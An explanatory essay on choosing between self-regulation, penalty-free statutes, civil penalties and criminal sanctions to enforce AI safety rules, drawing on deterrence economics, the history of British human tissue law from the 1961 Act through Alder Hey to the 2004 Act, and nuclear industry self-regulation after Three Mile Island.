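# Self-regulation, statutes without penalties, civil fines or criminal law: how to enforce AI safety rules

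## The four ways a safety rule can be backed

An AI safety rule is a requirement meant to keep an artificial intelligence system from causing serious harm. Some rules govern how a company builds and tests a model. They might require the company to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to protect the model's files from theft. Others require the company to disclose information, such as reports of accidents, to a government office. Many recent rules apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts, often based on the computing power used in training.

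Companies can promise to follow an AI safety rule and police themselves. A legislature can instead make the rule a legal duty with no penalty, let a court or regulator fine companies that break it, or make breaking it a crime. People who agree on what AI developers ought to do still disagree about which of these four approaches to use, because the choice affects how often companies obey, how willing they are to admit failures, and who is held responsible for harm.

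A rule's content is separate from its backing. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), found American and European lawmakers converging on one approach, which is to assess an AI system's risks and then reduce them. The legal force behind it varied a lot. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary risk framework, while the European Union was drafting product safety law based on much the same idea.

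### What makes a rule enforceable

An enforceable rule needs a stated duty, someone who can detect a breach, someone with the power to act on it, and a consequence for the company at fault. If any one of these is missing, the others have very little effect.

The duty has to be definite enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has met it. "Send these test results to the regulator before release" is definite enough, but "develop AI responsibly" is not. The drafter must also choose whether to target dangerous conduct or the harm it causes. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, gives the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can penalise the company for using the tank, or only if the tank ruptures. A penalty for the conduct can be smaller, since it only has to match the expected harm (the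 harm multiplied by the chance that it happens), so a company with limited assets is more likely to be able to pay it. This matters a lot in AI because the worst accidents could cost more than any developer owns. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate the expected harm of skipping a particular safety test, and actual harm is often easier to measure.

How easy violations are to detect depends heavily on the rule. An official can easily check whether a company submitted a model for review before release. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that it is much harder to check whether the company's internal safety practices match its public commitments. Enforcing such duties relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and miss more violations.

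Somebody then needs the power, expertise and budget to enforce the rule. *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010), a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example of what happens without effective enforcement. A 1996 statute made it an offence to employ illegal migrant workers. The duty was clear and the statute set a penalty, but prosecutors used the offence only about once a year between 1998 and 2004, so employers had little reason to worry about it.

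Victims can do some of the enforcement themselves by suing for damages. According to Polinsky and Shavell, private suits work well when victims know who hurt them, which may be why accident law is mostly enforced privately. When the culprit is unknown or hard to find, society may have to rely on public investigators, as it does for many environmental and safety violations. Private suits can run alongside any kind of public enforcement and, unlike penalties paid to the state, they compensate the victim.

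### The four options

Self-regulation means that people or firms write and enforce their own rules, with no legal duty to obey them. In AI, it is usually built on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make. A trade body can expel a member that breaks its promise, and customers or staff can leave, but no official can punish the company just for changing its mind.

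A statute without penalties imposes duties but sets no punishment for breaking them. Britain's Human Tissue Act 1961, which covered the use of organs and tissue from the dead, is an example. A company that ignores such a statute is still breaking the law, and officials can say so publicly.

A civil penalty is money that a court or regulator orders a wrongdoer to pay the state, without a criminal conviction. The same laws often allow the court or regulator to order the wrongdoer to stop an activity or repair the damage. A criminal sanction is a punishment that follows a conviction, such as a fine, prison or the dissolution of a company.

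In their typical forms the four compare as follows.

| | Self-regulation | Penalty-free statute | Civil penalty | Criminal sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | The firms themselves, or a body they set up | A ministry or agency, through guidance and advice | A regulator or government lawyer | A public prosecutor, in a criminal court |
| Standard of proof | Whatever the firms' own rules set | None, since there is no penalty to impose | Usually "more likely than not" | Beyond reasonable doubt |
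| Mental element | Whatever the firms' own rules set | Rarely matters | Often none | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness; none under strict liability |
| Who pays | The firm, in lost business or membership | Nobody pays the state; the firm may lose reputation | The firm, and so its shareholders | The firm, and convicted individuals with their own money or liberty |
| Stigma | Slight, unless the press takes an interest | Slight to moderate | Moderate | High |

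Stigma is harder to measure than anything else in the table, but lawyers take it seriously. The Law Commission provisionally proposed reserving criminal law for wrongdoers who deserve the stigma of conviction because they did something seriously reprehensible, and repealing minor offences wherever a civil penalty would punish and deter about as well. Part of the worry is that if filing a form late is a crime, the public can no longer infer much about a company from its conviction.

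### Proof and state of mind

Criminal cases have a higher standard of proof than ordinary civil cases. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil court need only find that the claim is more likely true than not. The same evidence can therefore support a civil penalty but not a conviction. Criminal cases are also slow. Two British regulators, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, told a government review that many of their cases took most of a year from discovering an offence to prosecuting it. Even when a regulator won, the sentencing judge might lack the specialist knowledge to choose a suitable punishment.

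For most offences a prosecutor must also prove a mental element, the state of mind that makes the act a crime. The same act can carry different penalties depending on that state of mind. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, a person who negligently discharges a pollutant without a permit faces up to a year in prison for a first offence, and one who does so knowingly faces up to three, according to the EPA's *criminal provisions water pollution*.

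A guilty state of mind is hard to prove against a company, because a company has no mind and the court has to use somebody else's. English courts traditionally applied the identification doctrine, under which the prosecutor must prove that a director or someone equally senior personally had the guilty state of mind. The Law Commission thought this close to unworkable for big companies. If a regional manager pays a bribe to win a contract, the company escapes liability unless a director was involved. In a small firm the director probably was, so prosecutors have a reason to pursue small firms, and large firms have a reason to keep their directors ignorant. Parliament widened the test in 2023 to cover senior managers, at first for economic crimes. A frontier developer with thousands of staff, where many teams each make part of a safety decision, is much more like the large company than the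 small one.

Strict liability avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so nobody has to search the directors' emails for evidence of a guilty mind. Polinsky and Shavell observe that it also requires less of the regulator, which only has to measure the harm. Under a fault standard, the regulator must work out what proper behaviour would have been and then whether the defendant met it. Defining proper behaviour is unusually hard with AI because good practice keeps changing.

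Another argument for strict liability is that it discourages people from doing too much of a risky activity. A driver who is liable only when careless will drive carefully but ignore the accidents that careful driving still causes, and so will drive too many miles. Likewise, if a developer meets every required standard and owes nothing for the remaining harm, it has no financial reason to release fewer models.

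Strict liability can punish people who did everything right, which is a serious objection in criminal law because a conviction carries stigma. As a compromise, the Law Commission suggested letting courts apply a due diligence defence. The prosecutor would not need to prove fault, but a defendant who proved that it took due care to avoid the offence would be acquitted. The commission also suggested that the mental element of an offence should depend on how far the act is from the harm. A misleading statement in a licence application may be many steps away from any injury, so that offence ought to require something like intent or dishonesty.

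### Several kinds of backing in one statute

Legislatures can combine these options. The US Clean Water Act has administrative penalties that the environmental regulator imposes itself, civil penalties, and criminal offences graded by what the polluter knew. *CWA Criminal*, a short guide by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, sets out all three. A regulator that cannot prove knowledge, or does not think the case worth a trial, can still penalise the polluter another way.

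Britain's Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 links civil and criminal enforcement more closely. It lets regulators impose a fixed penalty or accept a company's undertaking to put things right. They can also issue a stop notice, which forbids an activity until the company has taken specified steps. Ignoring a stop notice is a crime, so criminal law backs the regulator's order, and a company that complies can avoid prosecution.

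### Consent requirements and oversight requirements

Safety rules also differ in whose agreement or scrutiny they require. A consent requirement makes an act lawful only if a named person has agreed to it. Illinois, for instance, requires companies to get people's permission before collecting data about their faces. Curl and Rozenshtein recount the case of Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database by copying billions of images from sites such as Facebook. A lawsuit alleging that the company had broken the Illinois law and other states' privacy laws led to a $50 million settlement.

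Under an oversight requirement, someone outside the activity must license, inspect, audit or approve it. California adopted one in September 2026 with "Adam's Law", which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits and exposes them to civil liability if they don't, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

Any of the four options can back a rule that requires oversight or one that requires consent. A developer could promise to hire an outside auditor, or a statute could require it to hire one without setting a penalty. The legislature could add a civil penalty for each missed audit, or make it a crime to release a model without one. Similarly, asking for a patient's consent before an operation can be a custom among surgeons or a legal duty they can be imprisoned for breaching. The choice between consent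 and oversight affects who is likely to notice a breach, because an auditor looks for breaches, while someone whose photograph a company copied without permission may never find out.

### When breaking the rule is cheaper than obeying it

Economists usually begin with a company that looks only at money. Call the cost of compliance C, and let it include any profit the company loses by delaying a product. Call the penalty S, and the chance that the company ends up paying it p. The company complies when

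C < p × S

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose a proper set of safety tests costs $1.5 million, the penalty for skipping them is $10 million, and one in ten companies that skip them has to pay. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million, so a company that skips the tests saves $500,000 on average, and it skips them. If the chance of a penalty doubles to one in five, the expected penalty rises to $2 million and the company runs the tests. Doubling the penalty to $20 million instead has the same effect, because the expected penalty is again $2 million.

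If a breach does harm h and the violator's chance of paying is p, the standard penalty is h/p, which makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. For example, if skipping the tests causes $4 million of harm and the chance of paying is one in ten, the penalty should be $40 million. The economist Gary Becker went further in 1968, arguing that the state can save money by setting the fine as high as possible and employing fewer inspectors, because inspectors cost money while a fine only transfers it from one party to another.

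Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons why this goes wrong outside the simplest case. A company cannot pay more than it owns. A small chance of a ruinous fine harms people who dislike risk by more than the fine's average cost, and that harm is also a loss to society. Courts also make mistakes, and deterrence weakens both when they clear the guilty and when they penalise the innocent. The company in the earlier example faces a one-in-five chance of investigation and a $10 million penalty. If courts wrongly clear a fifth of the guilty companies that come before them and wrongly penalise a tenth of the innocent ones, breaking the rule carries a 16% chance of a penalty and obeying it carries a 2% chance. Obeying then lowers the company's expected penalty by only $1.4 million, which is less than the tests cost, so it goes back to skipping them. A stricter standard of proof should clear more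 of the guilty and penalise fewer of the innocent, so it could strengthen or weaken deterrence overall.

The variables p and S may not deserve equal weight. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and they conclude that spending on monitoring AI companies may achieve more than higher statutory penalties. Much of the research behind that view concerns individuals who commit ordinary crimes. A large company whose lawyers can estimate its legal exposure may behave more as the simple formula predicts, though the people who run it also have careers and reputations to lose, which the formula omits unless S includes them.

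Each of the four options already has an example in AI:

- Self-regulation: the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits but took on no new regulatory requirements, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- Penalty-free statute: Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), under which businesses must cooperate with government measures but face no penalty if they refuse.
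- Civil penalty: California's SB 53, under which large frontier developers face up to $1 million per violation, even for breaking a safety framework they wrote themselves (California Business and Professions Code, *§ 22757.15* (2025)).
- Criminal sanction: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill with prison terms of up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

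## How British human tissue law went from professional custom to criminal offences

The AI examples are too recent to show how well each kind of enforcement works. British law on organs and tissue from the dead has a much longer record, and it has used three of the four options in turn. Until 1961 doctors relied mainly on professional custom. The Human Tissue Act 1961 then gave them legal duties without penalties. Most of its replacement came into force in 2006, and since then people who break the rules have risked up to three years in prison.

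In rough outline, for decades doctors ignored a statute that had no penalties, and after a scandal Parliament brought in prison sentences. This history can be used to argue for criminal law, but the missing penalties were only one of several things wrong with the old law.

### The 1961 Act

Parliament passed the *Human Tissue Act 1961* largely because surgeons were starting to transplant organs and wanted to be sure they could take them lawfully. The Act allowed whoever was "lawfully in possession" of a body, which usually meant the hospital where the patient had died, to authorise the removal of parts for treatment, teaching or research. If the patient had not asked for this, the hospital first had to make "such reasonable enquiry as may be practicable". It could then go ahead if it had no reason to believe that the patient had objected or that any surviving relative did.

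The hospital therefore needed only an absence of objections, not anyone's consent, as the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Interim Report* (2000) later stressed. A doctor who made less effort to ask relatives was less likely to hear an objection. It was unclear how many relatives a hospital had to contact, or how long it had to look for them while a kidney was becoming unusable. An official advisory group considered these problems in 1969 and produced a list of questions.

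The Act created no offences or fines and provided for no inspectors. Its main clause made removal lawful if the hospital had followed the procedure, and another clause preserved anything that was already lawful, so a lawyer could argue that the Act prohibited very little.

Most post-mortems also took place under different rules. Coroners, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths, can order a post-mortem without the family's agreement. In 1984 they ordered about 138,000 in England and Wales, while hospitals arranged about 21,000. A pathologist working for a coroner could keep material that helped explain the death for as long as the coroner needed it. Many pathologists believed they could then use it for research without asking anyone.

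Michael Green, a pathologist who qualified in 1960, described the customs of the time to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry. His teachers had told him to ask families politely for permission but not to go into detail, because the relatives might get upset and refuse. When the 1961 Act came in, he recalled, managers and clinicians thought they already complied because they had a consent form that relatives signed.

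### Breaches, apologies and circulars

In the doctoral thesis *Human tissue legislation in the United Kingdom 1952-2006*, McNeish uses government archives to reconstruct the early breaches that reached ministers. In 1968 an elderly woman died at Hillingdon Hospital. A hospital official asked a relative for permission to take her eyes for research, and the relative refused outright. Two days later, when the family came to arrange the funeral, they discovered that somebody had taken her eyes anyway.

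The junior doctor responsible said he had not known that he needed consent. The official investigation decided that the woman's stepdaughter and the stepdaughter's son did not count as "relatives" under the Act, so the refusal may have had no legal force. The Act set no penalty. An official reported the doctor to the General Medical Council, which registers and disciplines British doctors. The council replied in February 1969 that it could act only over "infamous conduct in a professional respect", and that its president did not think this case raised that question. A consultant reprimanded the doctor, the minister sent the family a note of deep regret, and nobody took the case further.

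Other cases ended similarly. In 1970 a man twice refused to let doctors take brain tissue from his dead wife. Somebody took it anyway, and the husband received an official apology. A few years later, without anyone's consent, a Birmingham surgeon authorised the removal of a 17-year-old's kidneys after a road accident while the boy's parents were abroad. A minister looked into the case, decided not to act, and promised hospitals better guidance.

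In 1969 civil servants noted that the 1961 Act created no offences, and one of them wrote that pathologists seemed to be taking tissue for other purposes without specific consent. They proposed to reword the consent form and leave the law alone. The Royal College of Surgeons preferred to leave the form alone too, because it thought the public tacitly accepted what doctors were doing. In 1971 officials set out three options: amend the law to match medical practice, tighten it, or do nothing. They warned that doing nothing might sooner or later produce "an awkward case weakening public confidence in the profession". Parliament made no major change to the Act for another thirty years.

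In June 1975 the health department instead sent hospitals an advisory circular explaining the Act, but a newspaper report the following year showed that it had had little effect. In August 1976 *The People* reported that mortuary staff at Nottingham General Hospital were collecting pituitary glands from the dead in batches of 500, without relatives' permission, and sending them off for £100 a batch. The Medical Research Council, a public body that funds research, was then running a trial that treated 450 patients with growth hormone extracted from such glands. The treatment required about 60,000 glands a year, while doctors in England and Wales carried out roughly 130,000 post-mortems a year.

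A senior pathologist at the hospital told the reporter that the Act was about transplants, not "mushing up a little gland". The Medical Research Council said it had assumed pathologists were obeying the law. The chief medical officer asked his regional officers how well hospitals had followed the 1975 circular. The officer for Nottingham's region replied that hospitals there had mostly overlooked it. He expected the same answer from the other regions, and thought Nottingham's "main fault was being exposed".

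The department issued another circular in 1977, with a standard consent form. A working party of the Royal College of Pathologists approved of it in general but noted that it did not seem mandatory. The working party also predicted that pathologists would either lose valuable material or keep it by saying they needed it for diagnosis. Bernard Knight, a forensic pathologist, wrote privately that year that doctors were really collecting pituitary glands from coroners' cases under the "Blind Eye Act".

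In 1985 the college published an article by Knight explaining that a coroner could not authorise a pathologist to keep tissue for teaching or research, and that the pathologist needed permission under the 1961 Act. The college reprinted it in 1990 because members were still asking about the law. Between the two printings, the Home Office sent coroners its own circular. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry later described all this advice as intermittent.

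The state was among the main users of the tissue, which made matters worse. From the 1950s the Medical Research Council collected bones, many of them from infants and children, to measure radioactive strontium from nuclear weapons tests. A Scottish review found no evidence that the 1961 Act had made any difference to the practice, and one witness told it that by then the research had "a momentum of its own". Another inquiry, which reported in 2010, examined how organs from 64 workers at the Sellafield nuclear site had ended up in laboratories. It called the pathologists "profoundly ignorant" of the Act, and found that coroners had helped a state-owned nuclear company and two public research bodies to get organs without checking for consent.

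### Whether a breach was a crime at all

The 1961 Act set no penalties, but lawyers were unsure whether breaking it was still a crime. Under an old English common law doctrine, disobeying a statute could be a crime even when Parliament had set no punishment for it. In *R v Lennox-Wright* (1973) a judge let prosecutors use this doctrine against a man who had removed eyes from a body without being a qualified doctor.

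Two academic lawyers, P. D. G. Skegg in 1974 and Ian Kennedy in 1976, then asked what liability, if any, a doctor faced for ignoring the Act. The wording made this hard to answer. The Act plainly prohibited anyone but a registered doctor from removing a body part. But a doctor who failed to ask the relatives merely lost the protection that the Act offered, and a prosecutor still had to show that taking the organ was wrong on some other ground. A family could not easily sue either, because English law traditionally recognised no property in a corpse.

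According to McNeish, Kennedy concluded that it was extraordinarily difficult to be sure anyone could guarantee the Act's basic provisions in practice, and that lawmakers should stop ignoring this. Prosecution became even less likely in 1986, when the High Court held that breaking a statute was a crime only if Parliament had intended it to be one. Hardly any doctors had studied all this, but one who had done so carefully would have concluded that the expected penalty was close to zero.

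### Bristol and Alder Hey

The awkward case that officials had predicted emerged from an inquiry, chaired by Kennedy, into the deaths of children after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. In September 1999 Robert Anderson, a professor who studied malformed hearts, told the inquiry about the collections of children's hearts that hospitals around the country had built up. He said the largest, at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool, held about 2,500. Parents began to telephone hospitals after he gave this evidence.

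Bristol's pathologists had carried out 265 post-mortems on children who died after heart surgery, 220 of them for the coroner. Many parents learned only years later that they had buried a child without its heart. One father, Nigel Dymond, said the hospital had asked to keep his daughter's heart, he and his wife had refused, and it had kept the heart and part of her lungs anyway. Several other parents said they would probably have agreed if anyone had asked.

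Some doctors feared that families would refuse. Others thought that they were sparing the family, or that the signature on the form already covered everything. Asking would have taken little effort, and pathologists would still have obtained many of the hearts. This evidence fits poorly with the simple picture of a rule-breaker who weighs the burden of complying against the expected penalty.

The inquiry published its interim findings in May 2000. Kennedy (2000), in *Letter to the Chief Medical Officer for England*, called the law "obscure, uncertain and arcane". He considered a new code of practice with proper enforcement mechanisms essential, and thought it possible under existing law. Changing the law to include the code was "desirable but not essential". Although Kennedy had complained in 1976 that nobody could guarantee the Act's provisions, he did not insist on criminal offences in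 2000.

Eight months later the government went further than he had asked. On 30 January 2001 Alan Milburn, the health secretary, presented to the House of Commons the report of a separate inquiry into Alder Hey, led by the barrister Michael Redfern. According to his statement in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the hospital's professor of pathology, Dick van Velzen, ordered staff between 1988 and 1995 to remove every organ from every child who had a post-mortem, even when parents had told him explicitly that they did not want a full examination. He lied to parents, colleagues and managers, falsified reports and stole medical records. Researchers never used the vast majority of the organs. Despite many complaints about him, neither the hospital nor the University of Liverpool stopped him.

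On the same day Milburn published a census of organs held across the health service in England. Hospitals had kept about 105,000, and 25 hospitals held 88% of them. At least 16,500 organs and tissues, about a sixth of the total, appeared to be held illegally, because pathologists had kept them after coroners' post-mortems had established the cause of death. Many of the rest may well have been lawful, or at least not clearly unlawful, because the law and the forms were so loose. It is therefore not clear that penalties for breaking the existing rules would have prevented most of the collection.

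Milburn complained that the 1961 Act "does not even contain penalties for breaches of its provisions". He promised to require informed consent and to make ignoring it a crime. He also said the old law confused staff. The Redfern inquiry had found that none of the doctors who gave evidence could remember reading the Act before they prepared for the inquiry.

Van Velzen's case is a better argument for outside inspection than for criminal penalties. Some of what he did, such as stealing records, was probably already a crime, and that had not stopped him. Kennedy's enforced code might have changed the behaviour of the many pathologists who meant well, but if hospital managers had enforced it, those at Alder Hey would have had to act on the sort of complaints they had been failing to investigate. The General Medical Council, which had declined to discipline the Hillingdon doctor in 1969, struck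 van Velzen off in 2005, ten years after he left Alder Hey.

Families also brought civil claims. The Alder Hey parents settled theirs. A second group action, covering other hospitals, brought together 2,140 claims, and in 2004 the High Court decided three of them as test cases. Only one of the three succeeded, for negligence.

### The Human Tissue Act 2004

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Human Tissue Act 2004* requires consent to remove, store or use human material for certain purposes, including research, transplantation and public display. The person's own decision comes first. If an adult died without making one, a representative they had appointed can decide, and after that a relative or close friend. The Act ranks relatives and friends, from a spouse or partner down to a "friend of longstanding", and a hospital needs the agreement of only one person at the highest available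 rank. This removed most of the old uncertainty about whom to ask.

Anyone who goes ahead without consent commits an offence, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison, a fine, or both. The same maximum applies to the crimes of falsely telling someone that consent exists, using donated material for a purpose that is not permitted, and trading in organs for transplant. The *Human Tissue Act 2004* also makes it an offence to hold someone's bodily material with the intention of analysing its DNA without consent.

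To prove the main offence, a prosecutor does not need to show that the doctor meant to act without consent, but a doctor who reasonably believed that there was consent, or that the activity fell outside the rule, is not guilty. An honest but unreasonable mistake is no excuse, so the Hillingdon doctor could hardly have used ignorance of the rule as a defence. This standard lies between strict liability and an ordinary crime of intent, and it resembles the due diligence defence that the Law Commission later suggested.

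Parliament also created a regulator, the Human Tissue Authority. It is another offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to carry out a post-mortem or store tissue from the dead for research without a licence from the authority or a specific exemption. Each licence names an individual who must make sure that staff are suitable and follow proper practices. The authority also writes codes of practice. Breaking a code is not an offence in itself, but the authority can take it into account in its licensing decisions. This is close to the enforced code that Kennedy had called essential, so Parliament in effect adopted both of his recommendations and added prison sentences.

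The Act's consent rules have large gaps. They do not apply to anything a coroner authorises for the coroner's own purposes, although the post-mortem itself needs a licence. They also exempt material that hospitals already held for one of the listed purposes when the law came into force. A hospital could therefore keep storing and using organs from the old collections without consent, even though those collections were the reason for the Act.

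### What researchers won, and what Scotland did differently

Medical researchers had supported better rules for organs from dead children, but they objected when the bill also covered tissue from living patients. Surgeons remove tumours and biopsies every day. Laboratories need only a small part of each for diagnosis and archive the rest, which may become useful for research years later. By then the patient may have moved away or may not want to be reminded of the illness. Researchers told Parliament that the bill could stifle this work or make it a crime.

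They won an exception, which *From 'Consent or Anonymise' to 'Share and Protect'* (Blewett, 2021) describes in detail. Researchers may use tissue from living patients without consent if an ethics committee has approved the project and they do not have, and are unlikely to get, information that identifies the patient. Blewett thinks Parliament drew this too narrowly because it misunderstood data protection law, which did not force a choice between consent and anonymity. Much research depends on knowing a patient's age, sex or address, which together may identify someone. Data holders who are unsure whether they may share such details tend to refuse. In her view, the law now discourages some research that most patients would support. She doesn't show how much of the caution comes from the threat of prosecution and how much from data protection rules, which have their own penalties.

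Scotland passed its own Human Tissue (Scotland) Act in 2006, which uses "authorisation" where the English law uses "consent". The Human Tissue Authority's *Legislation* treats the two as expressions of the same principle. A larger difference is that, for research samples, the Scottish law covers only material from the dead, according to *Pathology and regulation for research in the UK*, so Scottish researchers avoided much of the English argument about surplus tissue. Scotland also created criminal penalties, but the English offence of working without a Human Tissue Authority licence does not apply there. McNeish asks in the heading of his chapter on Scotland whether this was "a more proportionate response".

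### Enforcement since 2006

The threat of prison did not bring every hospital up to standard. In 2013, about seven years after the Act came into force, Medical Xpress' *Hospital trusts fall short of recommended standards on post mortem consent* reported a survey of hospital trusts in England and Wales, published in the *Journal of Clinical Pathology*. Many of the trusts fell short of recommended practice on obtaining consent. That is not necessarily a crime, and handling the conversation badly is much less serious than never having it.

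There seems to be no published total of prosecutions under the Act, but convictions look rare. When a court convicted someone in October 2023, the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, published a notice about it, *UK conviction for Human Tissue Act offence* (2023). It had referred the case to the police about three years earlier, in 2020. A low number of convictions could mean that the threat of prosecution works, that hospitals now have better forms and training, or that nobody notices most breaches.

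Later changes have widened the law and tried to improve detection. Since July 2022, British residents who buy or sell organs for transplant anywhere in the world can face prosecution at home. Since April 2024, clinicians in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had to report any reasonable suspicion of a transplant offence and any patient who has had a transplant abroad.

The worst failure since 2006 happened in hospital mortuaries, not in research. David Fuller, a maintenance supervisor at hospitals in Kent, sexually abused the bodies of at least 100 women and girls in the mortuaries between 2005 and 2020. His conduct was already a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, and for most of that time the mortuaries also needed a licence from the Human Tissue Authority. Police discovered the abuse only after they arrested him for two murders he had committed in 1987.

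The government set up an inquiry under Sir Jonathan Michael. In its first report, in November 2023, the inquiry blamed failures of management, governance and regulation, and a persistent lack of curiosity. Fuller had gone into the mortuary 444 times in a single year, and nobody had asked why. In its second report, in July 2025, the inquiry looked beyond the hospitals in Kent and found that oversight of the care of the dead was partial, ineffective and in some areas missing. Funeral directors, for example, had no statutory regulator.

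In September 2024 the Human Tissue Authority, one of the bodies under criticism, had asked Michael to consider a general legal duty to maintain the dignity of the dead, which several other countries already had (*HTA letter to Chair of Fuller Inquiry*, 2024). A paper by one of its board members, the barrister David Lock, explored how criminal and civil law could enforce the duty together. The 2004 Act had concentrated on consent and a list of medical and scientific purposes, and most of it did not apply to a man who let himself into a mortuary.

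As part of their response, ministers introduced a bill in February 2025 that proposed to widen the offence of sexually abusing a corpse and raise the maximum sentence to seven years. A higher maximum would probably not have stopped Fuller, who was hiding two murders and had good reason to think that nobody was checking. Better control over who entered the mortuary might have stopped him.

### Whether the penalties made the difference

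Pathologists today probably rarely keep organs without permission. The threat of prison might be the reason, but other changes could also explain it. The same Act changed the duty itself. Doctors once had to check for objections, but now they have to obtain consent from a particular person, which also makes a breach much easier to identify. An outside body began to license mortuaries. Hospitals had already counted the organs they held, and pathologists had seen what happened to van Velzen.

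Practice had also begun to improve before Parliament acted. Bristol's professor of child health told the inquiry that for about four years staff had routinely kept small samples, and had kept a whole organ only if parents specifically agreed. One of the hospital's pathologists had been pressing for change since about 1990, and the Royal College of Pathologists published new guidelines in March 2000. The number of post-mortems that hospitals themselves carried out after deaths in hospital also fell by 83% between 1984 and 1998, which left fewer occasions to keep anything improperly.

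Doctors' ignorance of the 1961 Act complicates the argument. A penalty cannot deter somebody who has never heard of the rule, so on one reading, prison sentences would have achieved little before 2001 and doctors needed training instead. But doctors may not have known about the Act because it had no penalties. Hospitals and professional bodies tend to make sure that staff know about laws that could put them in prison, and the Royal College of Pathologists would probably have done more than reprint an old article if its members had been facing trial. McNeish asks whether sanctions would have changed doctors' behaviour but leaves the question open. Ignorance is a less likely explanation when a frontier AI developer breaks a statute, because it has lawyers who read the statutes that apply to it.

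Scotland might offer a better test, because it adopted criminal penalties without the same licensing system. If Scottish hospitals improved as much as English ones after 2006, licensing probably mattered less than the new offences, the new duty or the publicity. The comparison would still be rough, because Scottish doctors had also read about Alder Hey. Research on deterrence in other industries is probably a better guide to the effect of penalties alone.

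The evidence from before 2001 is stronger. For about forty years, a vague duty with no regulator and no clear consequence for breaking it failed to change what a respected profession did, despite a quarter of a century of circulars and articles. That is strong evidence against relying on a statute of that kind. It doesn't show that the remedy had to be criminal, because Parliament went straight from no penalties to prison sentences without first letting a regulator fine hospitals.

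## The case for self-regulation

People who favour self-regulation for AI have better examples in mind than British pathologists, who regulated themselves only loosely. The pathologists worked by custom, nobody inspected them, and the General Medical Council declined to discipline the doctor in the Hillingdon case. The advocates' main example is American nuclear power, where plant operators have inspected one another since 1980.

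### Knowledge, speed and reach

A frontier developer usually learns what its model can do before any official does, and it can rewrite its own rules within weeks. Legislators are slower, and the technology can change while they are drafting a law. Ball (2025) gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Several laws and bills set thresholds based on a model's characteristics. Developers then made models much better at reasoning by giving them extra training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these new models, which were plainly among the most capable in the world.

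A company can also apply the same safeguards in every country where it operates, whereas a national law applies only within that nation's borders. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, are mostly critical of voluntary commitments but count this among the advantages. They add that companies can try different methods and aim for something other than the lowest legal risk. A company that fears a fine may choose the safety test its lawyers can document most easily, even if another test would catch more problems.

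Supporters also expect companies to be more candid with each other than with the state. An engineer who tells a government office about a failed safeguard may be supplying evidence for a prosecution. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that nine of 16 AI companies shared safety information with other companies, and that two had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government. Fear of prosecution probably explains little of that gap, because hardly any AI safety rules carried penalties at the time. Sharing between rivals is also legally risky, because competition law limits what they can tell each other. Ball thinks they need a go-between, which could be a private body.

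A company that can change its rules quickly can also weaken them quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let itself relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, but no outsider had to approve it.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

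In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made much the same mistake, but nobody had passed on an effective warning.

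Before the end of 1979 the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to circulate lessons from events like this. It also inspects plants roughly every two years. A team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other companies spends about two weeks watching a plant's crews at work, then reports to the chief executive. The institute rates each plant and keeps the ratings from the public, but at an annual meeting it has shown the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much they disliked doing badly in front of their peers.

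Rees's title refers to the companies' shared exposure to one another's accidents. Suppose ten companies run reactors. A better safety programme would cost each company $10 million a year and cut its annual chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company that had it $600 million, and each of the other nine $200 million in new rules, shutdowns and lost public support. A company that adopted the programme alone would save 1% of $600 million, or $6 million a year, which is less than the programme costs. If all ten adopted it, each would also save $2 million a year from each of the other nine programmes, for a total of $24 million. Every company therefore gains from a scheme that makes all ten take part, although each would still prefer an exemption for itself.

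American law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute to the compensation if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Each operator's share can exceed $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a company that ignored the institute would risk its insurance.

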